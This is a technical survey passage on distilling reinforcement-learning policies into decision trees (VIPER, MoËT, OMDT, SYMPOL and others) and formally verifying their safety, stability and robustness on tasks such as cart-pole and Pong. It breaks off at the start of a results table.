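Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which a policy that agrees more often with the expert performs much worse than one that agrees less often. In a small version, a corridor has 19 positions, numbered −9 to 9, and the run starts at 0 and lasts at most 30 steps. An exit at position −8 leads down to a reward of 30. The right-hand end gives a reward of 29.5, and the left-hand end gives none. The expert walks left and takes the exit. From any position short of the right-hand end, it still has time to walk back and take the exit.

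A policy that always moves left agrees with the expert in nine of its ten decisions, but it walks past the exit and earns 0. A policy that always moves right earns 29.5, even though it disagrees with the expert in nine of its ten decisions.

The loss ℓ ranks the two policies correctly. The left-moving policy makes one mistake, which has a loss of 30. The right-moving policy's first eight mistakes have zero loss, because the expert could still turn round, and its ninth has a loss of 0.5.

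VIPER's weight w, however, would not fix the ranking here. It depends on the worst action a policy could take at each position, and in this problem an action that a position doesn't offer ends the run with no reward. Moving down does this everywhere in the corridor except at the exit, where moving left forfeits all the reward. So w is 30 at all nine positions on the expert's route, the resampling changes nothing, and a learner choosing between the two policies would still pick the one that moves left. Cart-pole has only two actions, so the worst action is the only wrong one and this failure can't occur.

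### How much smaller the trees are

The main evidence for the weighting comes from Atari Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. Bastani and colleagues fitted trees with maximum depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each score. For a perfect 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. The robustness check took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger DAgger tree.

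The teacher network worked from pixels, but these trees received the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the paddle's position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. The paper describes this state as seven-dimensional, although it lists eight variables. Another program has to extract these numbers from the image, and a proof about the tree does not cover errors in that program.

Later experiments did not reproduce the size advantage. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that on the original Atari Pong, trees of a given size did about equally well with or without the weighting. They offer possible reasons: their teacher had no well-estimated action values, their trees could compare two variables in one question, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. Marton, Grams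 and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, also saw little difference between VIPER and a DAgger-style method. Their depth-8 trees scored 480 and 476 on the 500-step cart-pole. The weighting may matter most for larger trees with good action values, but no experiment here isolates that combination.

VIPER's scores also vary so much between papers that a single published score is a weak basis for judging the method. On Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, Marton and colleagues report −169 at depth 8. *DiPRL* (2026) reports 164, against 283 for the PPO teacher, and Vasic and colleagues got about 215 from their best tree after trying depths up to 20.

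### Size, features and leaves

Limiting a tree's depth only loosely limits its size, since a tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees had about 1,800 leaves each at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. Limiting the number of leaves directly suits verification better. Vasic and colleagues chose a depth limit by raising the depth until neither reward nor fidelity improved, which happened at depth 8 for the 200-step cart-pole, 20 for Lunar Lander and 30 for Pong.

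More nodes do not always give a closer copy. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) copied a PPO network that switches connections in a power grid. A tree with 100 leaves chose the network's most probable action in 78.3% of test states, while a forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, did so in 63.3%. They suspect the cause was the labels, which they drew at random from the network's action probabilities, three per state. If the deployed network always takes its most probable action, that action is the better label.

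The choice of variables often makes a small tree hard to fit. In Pong, a useful test is whether the ball is above the paddle, but this compares two variables, and a single axis-aligned test checks only one. Kohler and colleagues added the difference between every pair of variables as a new variable. With 64 nodes, their trees matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games, while axis-aligned trees within the same limits did far worse. The number of differences grows quickly with the number of variables, so they first removed variables that never change. In the game Seaquest, this cut the variables from 172 to 54 and the possible pairs from 14,706 to 1,431. Testing differences gives a leaf's region slanted sides, but linear inequalities still describe it, and standard solvers can handle them.

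Leaves can also hold linear functions of the state. Bastani and colleagues used such leaves for a continuous version of cart-pole, so that the force varies smoothly within a box. A tree with three nodes got a perfect score. Its teacher was a controller computed from the known physics, because neither the original network nor the tree extracted from it was stable in the strict sense they wanted to prove.

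### Mixtures of trees

Vasic and colleagues' MoËT uses several trees and a linear rule, the gate, that selects which tree acts. Training alternates between adjusting the gate and refitting each tree, with more weight on the states the gate assigns to that tree. In the version meant for verification, only the tree the gate ranks highest acts.

The advantage is clearest when the right action changes along a diagonal. On a grid with 5 cells per side, a VIPER tree needed 9 nodes to reproduce such a policy exactly, and with 10 cells per side it needed 21. MoËT needed 3 in both cases. In cart-pole the best mixture had two trees with no questions at all, which reduces to one rule: push right if

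2.18·(cart position) + 7.22·(cart velocity) + 20.64·(pole angle) + 25.33·(angular velocity) > −1,

and push left otherwise. The rule matched the network's action more than 99% of the time, compared with 97% for a VIPER tree of depth 6, and both scored 200.

Mixtures take longer to verify as they grow. For a ten-step cart-pole property, verification took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two trees and up to 336 seconds with eight. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, judged the improvement over VIPER too small to justify the more complicated policy. But they wanted trees that people could read, and cutting the disagreement rate from 3% to under 1% matters much more when the network stays in control.

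### Teams of agents

When several agents act together, each needs its own tree. The simplest approach, which Milani and colleagues call IVIPER, is to run VIPER for one agent at a time while the networks control the others. Its weakness is that it trains each tree without accounting for the other trees' mistakes.

The paper's second algorithm, MAVIPER, collects data with all the trees in control. It weights each state by how much an agent would lose by taking its worst action, averaged over the other agents' possible actions. It grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it predicts whether each teammate's finished tree will choose the right action in each example, and discards examples where too few will.

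In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets so that an adversary could not tell which was the real one. With trees of depth 4 and a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded 33% of the time and MAVIPER's 77%. Judging from the trees, this is probably because MAVIPER's defenders each relied mostly on the position of a different target, while IVIPER's both relied on the position of the real one.

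Milani and colleagues intend to deploy the trees, so they measured the trees' success at the task rather than their similarity to the networks. Discarding examples makes sense for that purpose, but it is risky if the networks will stay in control, because the networks may visit the discarded states often.

### Training the tree directly

If the tree will be deployed anyway, it doesn't have to imitate anything. Vos and Verwer's 2023 method, OMDT, searches for the tree of a given size with the highest expected reward. It treats the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables x(s, a) record how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later steps counting slightly less, and the program maximises

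Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a),

where r(s, a) is the expected reward. One set of constraints keeps the visits consistent with the transition probabilities. Other variables, each 0 or 1, select a threshold for every question and an action for every leaf, and x(s, a) must be zero unless the leaf that s reaches selects a. The solver also maintains an upper limit on what any tree of that size could earn. When its best tree reaches the limit, it has proved that tree optimal.

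This requires a complete list of states and transition probabilities. The solver proved optimality on seven of the 13 test problems within two hours, and the largest of the 13 had 2,424 states. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that is orders of magnitude faster. On a problem with 1.5 million states, it made an existing tree 90% smaller and lost 1% of the optimal performance.

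Two other methods learn by trial and error. DTPO, from Vos and Verwer's 2024 paper, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. Each round runs the tree for 10,000 steps, estimates which actions did better than expected, raises their probabilities, and fits a new tree to the result. SYMPOL, from Marton and colleagues, uses gradients to adjust a tree's thresholds. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. SYMPOL therefore acts on the hard yes-or-no answers but computes its updates as if those answers changed smoothly. The policy is an ordinary axis-aligned tree throughout training, so it doesn't need a final conversion that could make it worse.

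The results go both ways. Higher is better in every row.

| Task | Direct method | Directly trained tree | VIPER tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 12×12 | OMDT | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Tic-tac-toe | OMDT | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Cart-pole, 500 steps | DTPO | 494 | 367 |
| Frozen Lake, 8×8 | DTPO | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Pendulum | DTPO | −628 | −207 |
| Cart-pole, 500 steps | SYMPOL | 500 | 480 |
| Lunar Lander | SYMPOL | −57 | −169 |
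| DistShift, a small maze | SYMPOL | 0.939 | 0.954 |

Imitation can waste leaves, as it did in Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses slippery ice and must avoid holes. The optimal policy often visits the right-hand side of the map, so VIPER used some of its eight leaves to copy what that policy does there. The resulting tree never reached that side, and it fell into holes on the left that it could have avoided with better use of those leaves. A tree with more leaves may waste less. In the DTPO experiments, with 16 leaves and a learned teacher, a VIPER tree crossed the same lake in 62% of runs, close to its teacher's 64%.

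The DTPO comparison partly reflects the quality of VIPER's teachers. VIPER's cart-pole teacher averaged only 306, less than the tree that scored 367. VIPER also failed on a navigation task where its teacher scored zero. With 128 leaves, DTPO and VIPER performed about equally well. SYMPOL's Lunar Lander tree beats small extracted trees but scores far below the network's 241 and below the larger VIPER trees that other groups report.

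A directly trained tree is not a copy of any network. It may choose different actions from a given network in most states and still earn the same reward, so a proof about the tree gives no evidence about that network. Direct training is therefore suitable only when the tree itself is deployed.

A tree used to study a network that stays in control has to imitate that network, and reward is a poor measure of how well it does so. The VIPER cart-pole tree with a perfect score disagreed with its network about 3% of the time. If those disagreements were independent, only about one in 450 runs of 200 steps would contain none. VIPER's weighting can make this worse because it gives little weight to states where a wrong action barely reduces reward, and disagreements in those states still matter when carrying guarantees over to the network. Leaving the states unweighted is better for this purpose.

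An exact copy is also possible for systems with finitely many states. The tool dtcontrol adds questions until the tree matches the given policy in every state. On a navigation problem with 125 states, its tree had 68 questions, while the optimal tree of depth 3 achieved the same reward with 7.

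## Proving a property of the tree

A proof about whole runs depends on the choice of start states, unsafe states, dynamics model and horizon. Three teams have verified trees on cart-pole, but they made these choices differently and so proved different properties. Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up for ten steps under simplified physics. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) proved that the pole stays within a narrow angle forever, but placed no limit on the cart's position. König and colleagues required both the pole and the cart to stay within their limits, and counted how many steps they could prove this for.

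### Encoding the run as a formula

Bastani and colleagues write "some run fails" as a logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, no run fails. Their solver, Z3, handles linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". An axis-aligned tree consists only of such inequalities, so it translates directly into a formula.

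The paper's main example is a toy version of Pong without an opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player loses if the ball reaches the bottom at least 4 units from the paddle's centre. The five state variables are the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The ball's vertical speed is always between 1 and 2 units per step.

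They wanted to prove that the tree never loses, but a formula can only describe a finite number of steps. So they proved that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it is there again within 40 steps, which is long enough for the slowest ball to travel all the way down and back up. The same argument applies each time the ball returns, so it always returns again. A missed ball never comes back, so the tree never misses. A property like this, which is guaranteed to hold again later whenever it holds now, is called an inductive invariant.

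The encoding works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into pieces S₁, S₂, … so that within each piece one linear rule βᵢ gives the next state. A piece combines one leaf of the tree with one case of the physics, such as a bounce off the left wall.
2. Create separate variables for the state at each step, s₀ to s₄₀.
3. For every step t and every piece i, require that if s_{t−1} is in Sᵢ, then s_t = βᵢ · s_{t−1}.
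4. Require that s₀ is in the upper half and that none of s₁ to s₄₀ is.
5. Ask Z3 for values that meet all these requirements at once.

The formula in the VIPER paper joins the requirements in step 3 with "or", but it should use "and". Each state lies in exactly one piece, so the if-then statements for the other pieces have false conditions and count as true. With "or", the ball could therefore move in any way and still satisfy the formula.

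Any values Z3 finds describe a complete losing run. Z3 found such a run for the original 31-node tree, and the proof holds for a repaired version. Each check took under five seconds.

Cart-pole was harder because its physics is nonlinear and Bastani and colleagues had no invariant for it. They replaced the physics with a linear rule, s_{t+1} = A·s_t + B·a_t, and limited the horizon to ten steps. Z3 then proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole's angle stays within a chosen limit from every standard start state.

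A ten-step check is short but not trivial, because a controller that always pushes the same way tips the pole past 12 degrees in about ten steps. Passing it is still weak evidence about a full run. All six trees that König and colleagues selected for their high scores pass a ten-step check, but two of them have concrete runs that fail before step 200.

The linear rule is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Replacing sin θ with θ, for example, causes an error of 0.04% at 0.05 radians and 0.7% at 12 degrees. But Bastani and colleagues did not bound the total error over the run, so the proof applies only to the linear model. They suggest enclosing the true physics between upper and lower piecewise linear bounds, which would let the proof cover the true physics too. The proof also does not constrain the cart's position, because in this variant the cart is meant to move right.

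Vasic and colleagues had to simplify the gate in their mixtures of trees because it contains exponentials, which Z3 handles badly. The exponential always increases with the score, so comparing the linear scores is enough to find the tree that acts.

Longer horizons make the formula harder to solve. Each step adds another set of variables and another choice of leaf, so a tree with L leaves allows up to L^H sequences of leaves over H steps. A solver can rule out many sequences at once, but it isn't guaranteed to.

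### Following sets of states

The other approach to verifying whole runs moves a set of states forward and splits it at the tree's thresholds. Schilling and colleagues' version covers continuous time, in which the tree chooses an action at regular intervals and the physical system keeps changing in between. Checking only at decision times can miss a failure, such as a drone leaving its safe corridor and returning before the next decision.

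In each control period, the verifier splits the set of states only at the tree's thresholds that pass through it. For each piece, it records one enclosure of all the states reachable from it during the period and another of those reachable at the end. It compares the first enclosure with the unsafe set and starts the next period from the second.

Their cart-pole tree has five nodes. It pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014. Otherwise, it pushes left if the angular velocity is at most −0.201, and right if it is higher.

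Suppose the angle and the angular velocity both start between −0.05 and 0.05, and the system follows the standard simulator's physics. The tree's first question splits this set at −0.014. The tree pushes left in the smaller piece. In the larger piece, every angular velocity is above −0.201, so the tree always pushes right. The set therefore reaches only two of the three leaves.

After one step, the smaller piece has angles from −0.051 to −0.013 and angular velocities from about 0.23 to 0.34. It crosses the −0.014 threshold, so the verifier has to cut it again. The larger piece has angles from −0.015 to 0.051 and angular velocities from about −0.35 to −0.23. It also crosses the threshold, but both leaves it reaches push left, so the verifier doesn't need to cut it. This makes three pieces after two decisions, although a tree with three leaves could have produced nine.

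In the worst case, every piece overlaps every leaf at every step. A tree with three leaves then produces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 pieces after ten steps, and about 850 billion after the 25 steps that Schilling and colleagues examined. In their experience, the size of the tree matters less than how often the moving sets straddle a threshold. A large tree can be easy to verify if the sets usually stay within one leaf or reach leaves that share an action.

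A second difficulty is that the enclosures are hard to cut exactly at a threshold. Schilling and colleagues describe each moving set by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval for the error. For example, x² − x + 1 with an error between −0.5 and 0.5 covers every value from 0.5 to 1.5 at x = 0. Because such a set is curved, the tool replaces it with the box around it before cutting. The box includes states that no run reaches, and the excess can grow with each further cut. Splitting the start set into smaller parts often helps, because a small set is more likely to stay on one side of a threshold.

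The largest test used a tree with 177 nodes that steers a simulated quadrotor drone. Schilling and colleagues fitted the tree to 500 of a network's decisions. They then proved that from every start position in a small square, the drone reaches its goal within 30 decisions and never leaves the corridor. The paper's table lists an average time of 84 seconds over ten runs for this proof, but its text says 6.5 minutes. An earlier team verified the network itself by splitting the start set into 16 parts, each of which took between 10 and 59 minutes. The two teams used different tools, so we can't tell how much of the difference in time comes from using a tree.

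Schilling and colleagues tried a general-purpose verifier on the cart-pole tree. It got through four control periods in 22 seconds and stalled in the fifth, when it first had to cut a set. Their own method handled all 25 periods in 15 seconds according to the paper's table, or 40 seconds according to its text. It showed that the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees.

### From 25 steps to unlimited time

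The cart-pole proof extends beyond 25 steps because of a fixpoint check. If all the current sets at some decision lie inside sets that the verifier has already followed forward, no later step can lead to a new state. Any bound that holds for the explored states then holds forever. Comparing two Taylor models is difficult, so the tool makes this check only immediately after a cut, when the sets are boxes.

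For cart-pole, the tool found a fixpoint in the pole's angle and angular velocity, but not in the cart's position and velocity. This is enough for a claim about the pole, because neither the tree's tests nor the pole's equations involve the cart's position or velocity. The fixpoint does not show that the cart stays on the track, and this tree, like the three-node tree from earlier, cannot correct a slow drift.

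The guarantee may also be for a slower pole than the one in the usual benchmark, unless the appendix simply misprints the equation. It divides the pole's angular acceleration by 2/3 + (5/11)cos²θ, whereas the standard simulator's constants give 2/3 − (1/22)cos²θ. Near upright, the printed equation makes the pole respond only a little over half as fast.

Schilling and colleagues also verified two small trees for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, and one that drives an underpowered car out of a valley within 132 steps. In a preliminary attempt, they could not verify a controller for a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down.

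### Limits on any method

A fixpoint may not exist, and no algorithm can decide every case where none does. Schilling and colleagues proved that verifying a tree over unlimited time is undecidable, even when the environment only adds the numbers in the chosen leaf to the state.

The proof builds a tree that runs a computer program. The program is a list of instructions for a machine with two counters, such as "add 1 to the first counter" or "jump to line 7 if the second counter is zero". Three state variables hold the two counters and the current line number. The tree's first questions identify the current line, and the leaf below carries out that line's instruction by changing the three variables. The system reaches its goal exactly when the program stops. Machines of this kind can perform any computation, so a method that always gave the right answer about such trees could determine whether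 any given program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible.

With a fixed horizon, the problem is decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Nobody knows an efficient method for all such problems. Checking a single decision by a tree is easy, so the difficulty comes from checking a whole run of decisions.

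Neither result rules out proofs for particular trees, as toy Pong and cart-pole show. The construction behind the PSPACE result also uses runs that can be exponentially long in the size of the tree, so it says little about how hard it is to check a property of a small tree over 200 steps.

### Computing a failure probability

The methods so far check for safety from every start state. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely a failure is. It applies to systems that have finitely many states and random events with known probabilities.

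In such a system, the tree fixes the action in each state, so combining it with the environment gives a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each one to each other. The usual procedure, described in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), is to write the chain in the modelling language PRISM, state the property as a formula, and give both to a model checker such as Storm.

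A PRISM model consists of whole-number variables with fixed ranges and rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this change with this probability". The example in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) has one variable that runs from 0 to 40 and another from 0 to 3, and each of its rules covers a single combination of their values. A tree allows a shorter description because all the states in a leaf's box share an action, so one condition can cover the box.

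The calculation works backwards from the end of the run. Let p_h(s) be the probability of reaching a bad state within h steps from s. It is 1 if s is already bad. Otherwise p₀(s) = 0 and

p_h(s) = Σ_{s′} P(s, π(s), s′) · p_{h−1}(s′),

where π is the tree. Averaging p_H over the start states, weighted by how likely each one is, gives the failure probability for the whole run.

Suppose a pole can be upright, leaning or fallen. An upright pole starts to lean with probability 0.01 per step. A leaning pole falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to upright. From upright, the chance of a fall is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 within two steps, 0.00199 within three, and about 18% within 200. A test of 20 short runs would probably show no falls.

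The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the chain. Cart-pole has four continuous variables, so a modeller has to divide them into cells, and 100 intervals per variable give 100 million cells. Two states in one cell can move to different cells under the same push, so the modeller has to estimate how often each move occurs, and errors in these estimates carry over into the result. Using a range for each probability instead of a single number gives a cautious bound, though the bound may be too wide to be useful. Farooq and Iqbal did not have to divide up continuous positions because their drones move on a grid, but they had to estimate the behaviour of neighbouring drones from simulated runs.

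Storm can sometimes avoid building the whole chain by exploring only the parts that matter for the property. It can also calculate the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve in the model, which helps separate faults of the tree from risks that no controller could avoid. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) shows how to calculate optimal policies for a game called Orchard, and uses a related tool, PAYNT, to search for small trees.

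### Grouping states for ensembles of trees

A single small tree sometimes copies a network poorly, and an ensemble of trees may do better. Each tree scores every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total score. An ensemble is harder to verify than a single tree because its action depends on a combination of leaves, one from each tree.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, verify ensembles by grouping states together. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about the state, such as "the nearest wall is more than one step away". With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ combinations of answers, and each combination forms one abstract state. The method then goes through these steps:

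1. Draw an arrow from one abstract state to another if the policy's action takes at least one real state in the first to a real state in the second.
2. Search for a path of arrows from a start state to an unsafe state that does not pass through a goal.
3. If no path exists, the policy is safe for unlimited time.
4. If a path exists, check whether a real run can follow it. If so, the policy is unsafe.
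5. If not, the path exists only because the groups are too coarse. Add predicates that split them, and start again.

Step 1 requires many small proofs about the ensemble. Jain and colleagues use Veritas, a solver built for tree ensembles, but it accepts only limits on single variables, and predicates can relate several variables, as in y − x = 3. They convert such a condition into extra trees, each covering one combination of values that violates it, such as x = 1 and y = 3. Each extra tree lowers the score of the action being examined so much that the action cannot win for that combination. Any solution that Veritas finds must therefore satisfy the condition. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the condition, so this works best when each predicate involves only a few.

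The experiments used ensembles of 5 to 30 trees that imitate networks. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, steering a small Turtlebot robot, and storing aircraft parts that arrive on Airbus's Beluga transport planes. In the Beluga task, a state is unsafe if every storage rack is full.

Veritas was at least ten times faster than the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi, except on the smallest block-stacking problems, where Gurobi kept up. On the tasks with whole-number variables, the ensembles were nearly always faster to verify than their networks, often by orders of magnitude. Jain and colleagues proved some ensembles safe within seconds, even though the proof for the network had not finished after 12 hours. The comparison with nuXmv, a collection of standard verification methods, was more even. Each approach did better on some tasks, though nuXmv solved none of the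 Turtlebot problems.

The ensembles chose the same action as their networks in almost all test states, apart from some on the Beluga task. Even so, one Turtlebot result shows how a proof can fail to transfer. Jain and colleagues copied a network that drives into a wall. The ensembles they verified were safe because they turned in the last step before the wall instead of moving forward, so verifying only the ensembles would not have revealed the network's collision. Nothing in the training encouraged this difference in behavior, and Jain and colleagues call it a coincidence.

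"Safe" in these proofs means that no run reaches an unsafe state before it reaches a goal. A policy that waits forever satisfies this, so the proof doesn't establish that the parts are ever delivered. Schilling and colleagues' quadrotor proof is stronger because it also shows that the drone reaches its goal. The Turtlebot model replaces the robot's nonlinear sensor readings with a range of possible readings. A proof of safety in this model also holds for the physics the model covers, but a failure found in the model may be impossible in reality.

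A newer method, from Schubert and Höller's *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (2026), does not use this grouping. It stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that can represent huge sets without listing their members. At each step, it finds which reached states lead the ensemble to choose each action, applies those actions, and adds the resulting states to the reached set. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. On the benchmarks with whole-number variables, it took less time than predicate abstraction and verified more policies. It requires every variable to be a whole number within fixed limits, so it does not apply directly to cart-pole.

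### Stability

Stability, as Bastani and colleagues define it, means that every run starting in some region around the upright position eventually settles at that position. A controller can keep the pole within 12 degrees without being stable in this sense, because the pole may never come to rest. An ordinary cart-pole tree cannot be stable because it always pushes with full force one way or the other. Bastani and colleagues therefore used the three-node tree with linear functions in its leaves, whose force can shrink to zero as the pole comes to rest.

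The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which acts like the height of a ball in a bowl. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing along a run. In one dimension, suppose that x changes at the rate −x + x³, and take V = x². Then V changes at the rate

2x · (−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²),

which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 and not zero. Every run that starts between −1 and 1 therefore settles at zero. A run that starts at 2 moves away, and the proof makes no claim about it.

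For cart-pole, whose state s has four variables, V takes the form sᵀPs, where P is a four-by-four table of numbers. Bastani and colleagues first choose P so that V decreases under a linear approximation of the physics. They then look for the largest ρ such that V still decreases, under a more accurate polynomial approximation, wherever V is at most ρ. The optimiser shows that the necessary polynomials are never negative by writing them as sums of squares. The calculation took 3.9 seconds, whereas a search that checked small regions one by one had covered 10⁻¹⁵ of the same volume after more than ten minutes.

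The verified region contains every state in which all four variables lie between −0.03 and 0.03. This box makes up 13% of the standard start set, in which each variable ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, though the full verified region may cover more. The proof treats the force as changing continuously, whereas the standard simulator updates it 50 times a second. The proof also does not bound the error of the polynomial approximation.

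The calculation uses only the linear function in the leaf that contains the upright position, and the paper then intersects the resulting region with that leaf's box. This step needs an extra condition because a run can leave the box while V is still decreasing, and a different leaf then takes over. To be safe, ρ has to be small enough for the whole region V ≤ ρ to fit inside the box.

In 2018, Bastani and colleagues knew of no way to verify a network's stability other than the slow search. Marzari and colleagues list later work that trains Lyapunov functions alongside networks and verifies both, so verifiable stability is no longer an advantage unique to trees.

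### Robustness of a single decision

Local robustness measures how far a state can shift before the policy changes its action. Checking it requires no dynamics model, which is why Bastani and colleagues used it for Atari Pong, where they had none.

For an axis-aligned tree, the answer is the distance to the nearest box with a different action. If a box has limits lᵢ and uᵢ on variable i, its distance from state s is

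max over i of max(lᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − uᵢ, 0),

which is the largest change that any single variable needs in order to enter the box. Taking the smallest such distance over all the boxes with a different action gives the robustness ε (here a distance, not a disagreement rate).

The five-node cart-pole tree pushes right when the pole has an angle of 0.01 and an angular velocity of −0.1. The nearest push-left boxes begin at an angle of −0.014 and at an angular velocity of −0.201, so they are 0.024 and 0.101 away. The robustness is the smaller of these distances, 0.024. This calculation treats a radian and a radian per second as equal, so the variables may need rescaling first.

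Bastani and colleagues calculate each distance with a linear program, which also works for slanted questions. The program should find the smallest ε at which the neighbourhood of s touches the other box, but the printed version has "max" instead of "min". No largest ε exists, because every larger neighbourhood also touches the box.

For the five Pong states in the earlier speed comparison with Reluplex, the tree's distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. They were faster to compute than the network's and accurate to 0.00001. Reluplex returns only yes or no for a given distance, so Bastani and colleagues ran it four times per state to find the network's distance to within 0.1. The tree was not a copy of this network, because the tree's teacher worked from pixels and Bastani and colleagues trained a second network on the tree's own variables for the test. Reluplex has since developed into Marabou,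 and α,β-CROWN is among the newer, more scalable verifiers.

A large distance shows that small errors in the measured state won't change the tree's action, but that action may still move the paddle the wrong way.

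## When the proof fails

A verifier can fail to prove that a tree is safe for three reasons. The tree may be unsafe, the verifier's enclosures may include unsafe states that no run reaches, or the computer may run out of memory before the verifier reaches the horizon. Identifying the reason is useful because only an unsafe tree needs repair.

Running out of memory is easy to recognise, because the verifier stops without having found a violation. The number of steps it completed is a lower bound on how long the tree stays safe. It is harder to tell an unsafe tree from an oversized enclosure, because the verifier reports a violation in both cases.

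### Real and spurious counterexamples

A counterexample is a run or a set of states that the verifier returns as evidence of failure. It is spurious if no real run fails in that way. The simplest test is to simulate some runs with the tree in control, starting from states in the region that led to the violation and calculating each next state exactly instead of enclosing it in a set. A single failing run proves that the tree is unsafe, at least in the simulator.

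If no run fails, the tree may still be unsafe, because the starting states that lead to failure may be rare. After N random runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/N. The next step is to split the start region into smaller parts and verify each one separately. Smaller sets have tighter enclosures, so splitting tends to remove a spurious violation or move it to a later step, but it can't remove a real one.

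König and colleagues tried such a split in 21 cases from 18 cart-pole trees, dividing the start region behind each reported violation into 16 parts. In 16 of the 21 cases, every part passed the check at the step where the verifier had first reported a violation. Those violations were therefore spurious, although the trees may still fail at a later step.

The verifier adds very little error at each step. In a sample of 18,581 boxes, the median excess was at most 0.02% of the true width. But even a small excess can cause problems at the tree's thresholds. For example, the five-node cart-pole tree from earlier pushes left if the angle is at most −0.014. If the true angles in a set go down to −0.01399 but the enclosure goes down to −0.01401, the verifier splits off a sliver of states and applies the left push to it, although no real run contains those states. From then on, the verifier follows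 a set that may move quite differently from any real run.

Spurious violations were much rarer in mountain-car, where the tree has to get an underpowered car in a valley to the goal within 200 steps. For each of six trees, König and colleagues divided the start positions into 1,024 regions and simulated 1,024 runs from every region. Of the 2,737 regions without a proof, 98.6% had at least one run that missed the goal.

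According to a heading in the paper, VESPA's counterexamples represent concrete failures. The measurements support this for mountain car but not for cart-pole. For cart-pole, the paper's only argument is that the counterexamples improve retraining. Even spurious counterexamples can do that, because a state close to failure is still useful to train on.

### A missed ball in toy Pong

The counterexample that Bastani and colleagues found in toy Pong was real. Their network averaged a perfect 250 over 50 games, and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it also played perfectly. But 50 games without a miss are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. From the starting state that Z3 found near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball.

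They studied this run and found two separate repairs. The first was to add a test at the top of the tree, which had been taking a clearly poor action in part of the state space. The test detects those states and selects a safer action. The second was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9, with the original tree unchanged. Z3 then proved for each repair that the player never loses.

The proof for the edited tree covers the original game. Lengthening the paddle makes the game easier, and the proof for that change covers only the easier version. Changing the system can still be a sensible repair if the designer controls the hardware. But neither proof covers the network, which did not have this fault but may have others.

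### Retraining from the states before a failure

In toy Pong, people read the counterexample and edited the tree by hand. VESPA does this work automatically, in a loop:

1. Follow sets of states forward until one leaves the safe limits, or until the horizon.
2. Take the part of that set outside the limits and trace it back through the actions that led there, undoing one step of physics at a time.
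3. Retrain the tree by reinforcement learning, starting half of the training runs in the traced-back regions and half in the usual start states.
4. Verify the new tree, discard it if it does worse than the old one, and repeat.

Tracing back is necessary because a tree can't learn to save a pole that has already fallen. For cart-pole, VESPA goes back ten steps, to states where the right push may still help and which ordinary training might never visit. For mountain-car, it goes back all 200 steps, because a failure to reach the goal only shows at the end and its cause may lie anywhere in the run. VESPA also keeps the usual start states in training so that the tree doesn't get worse at handling them.

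VESPA can represent sets as boxes or as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre point c plus every combination

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … with each ξᵢ between −1 and 1,

where the g's are fixed directions. In two dimensions this gives shapes such as slanted parallelograms. Suppose position and velocity are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, and the next position is position minus velocity. The true answer is 0. A box forgets that the two values are linked and gives a range from −2 to 2, while a zonotope with the single direction (1, 1) gives exactly 0.

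Zonotopes are less precise than boxes at the tree's thresholds. Cutting a box along a threshold gives two boxes, but cutting a zonotope generally gives pieces that are not zonotopes, so the verifier has to enclose each piece in a larger zonotope. König and colleagues therefore used boxes for cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often, and zonotopes for mountain-car, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other. To save memory, the verifier drops any set that lies inside another set with the same action. It also rounds every bound outwards, so a proof holds despite rounding errors in the calculation.

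The experiments compared VESPA with the same loop without counterexamples. That loop began all training runs in the usual start states but still used the verifier to accept or reject each new tree. The starting trees came from SYMPOL, so they did not imitate any network.

| Result | Before | VESPA | Loop without counterexamples |
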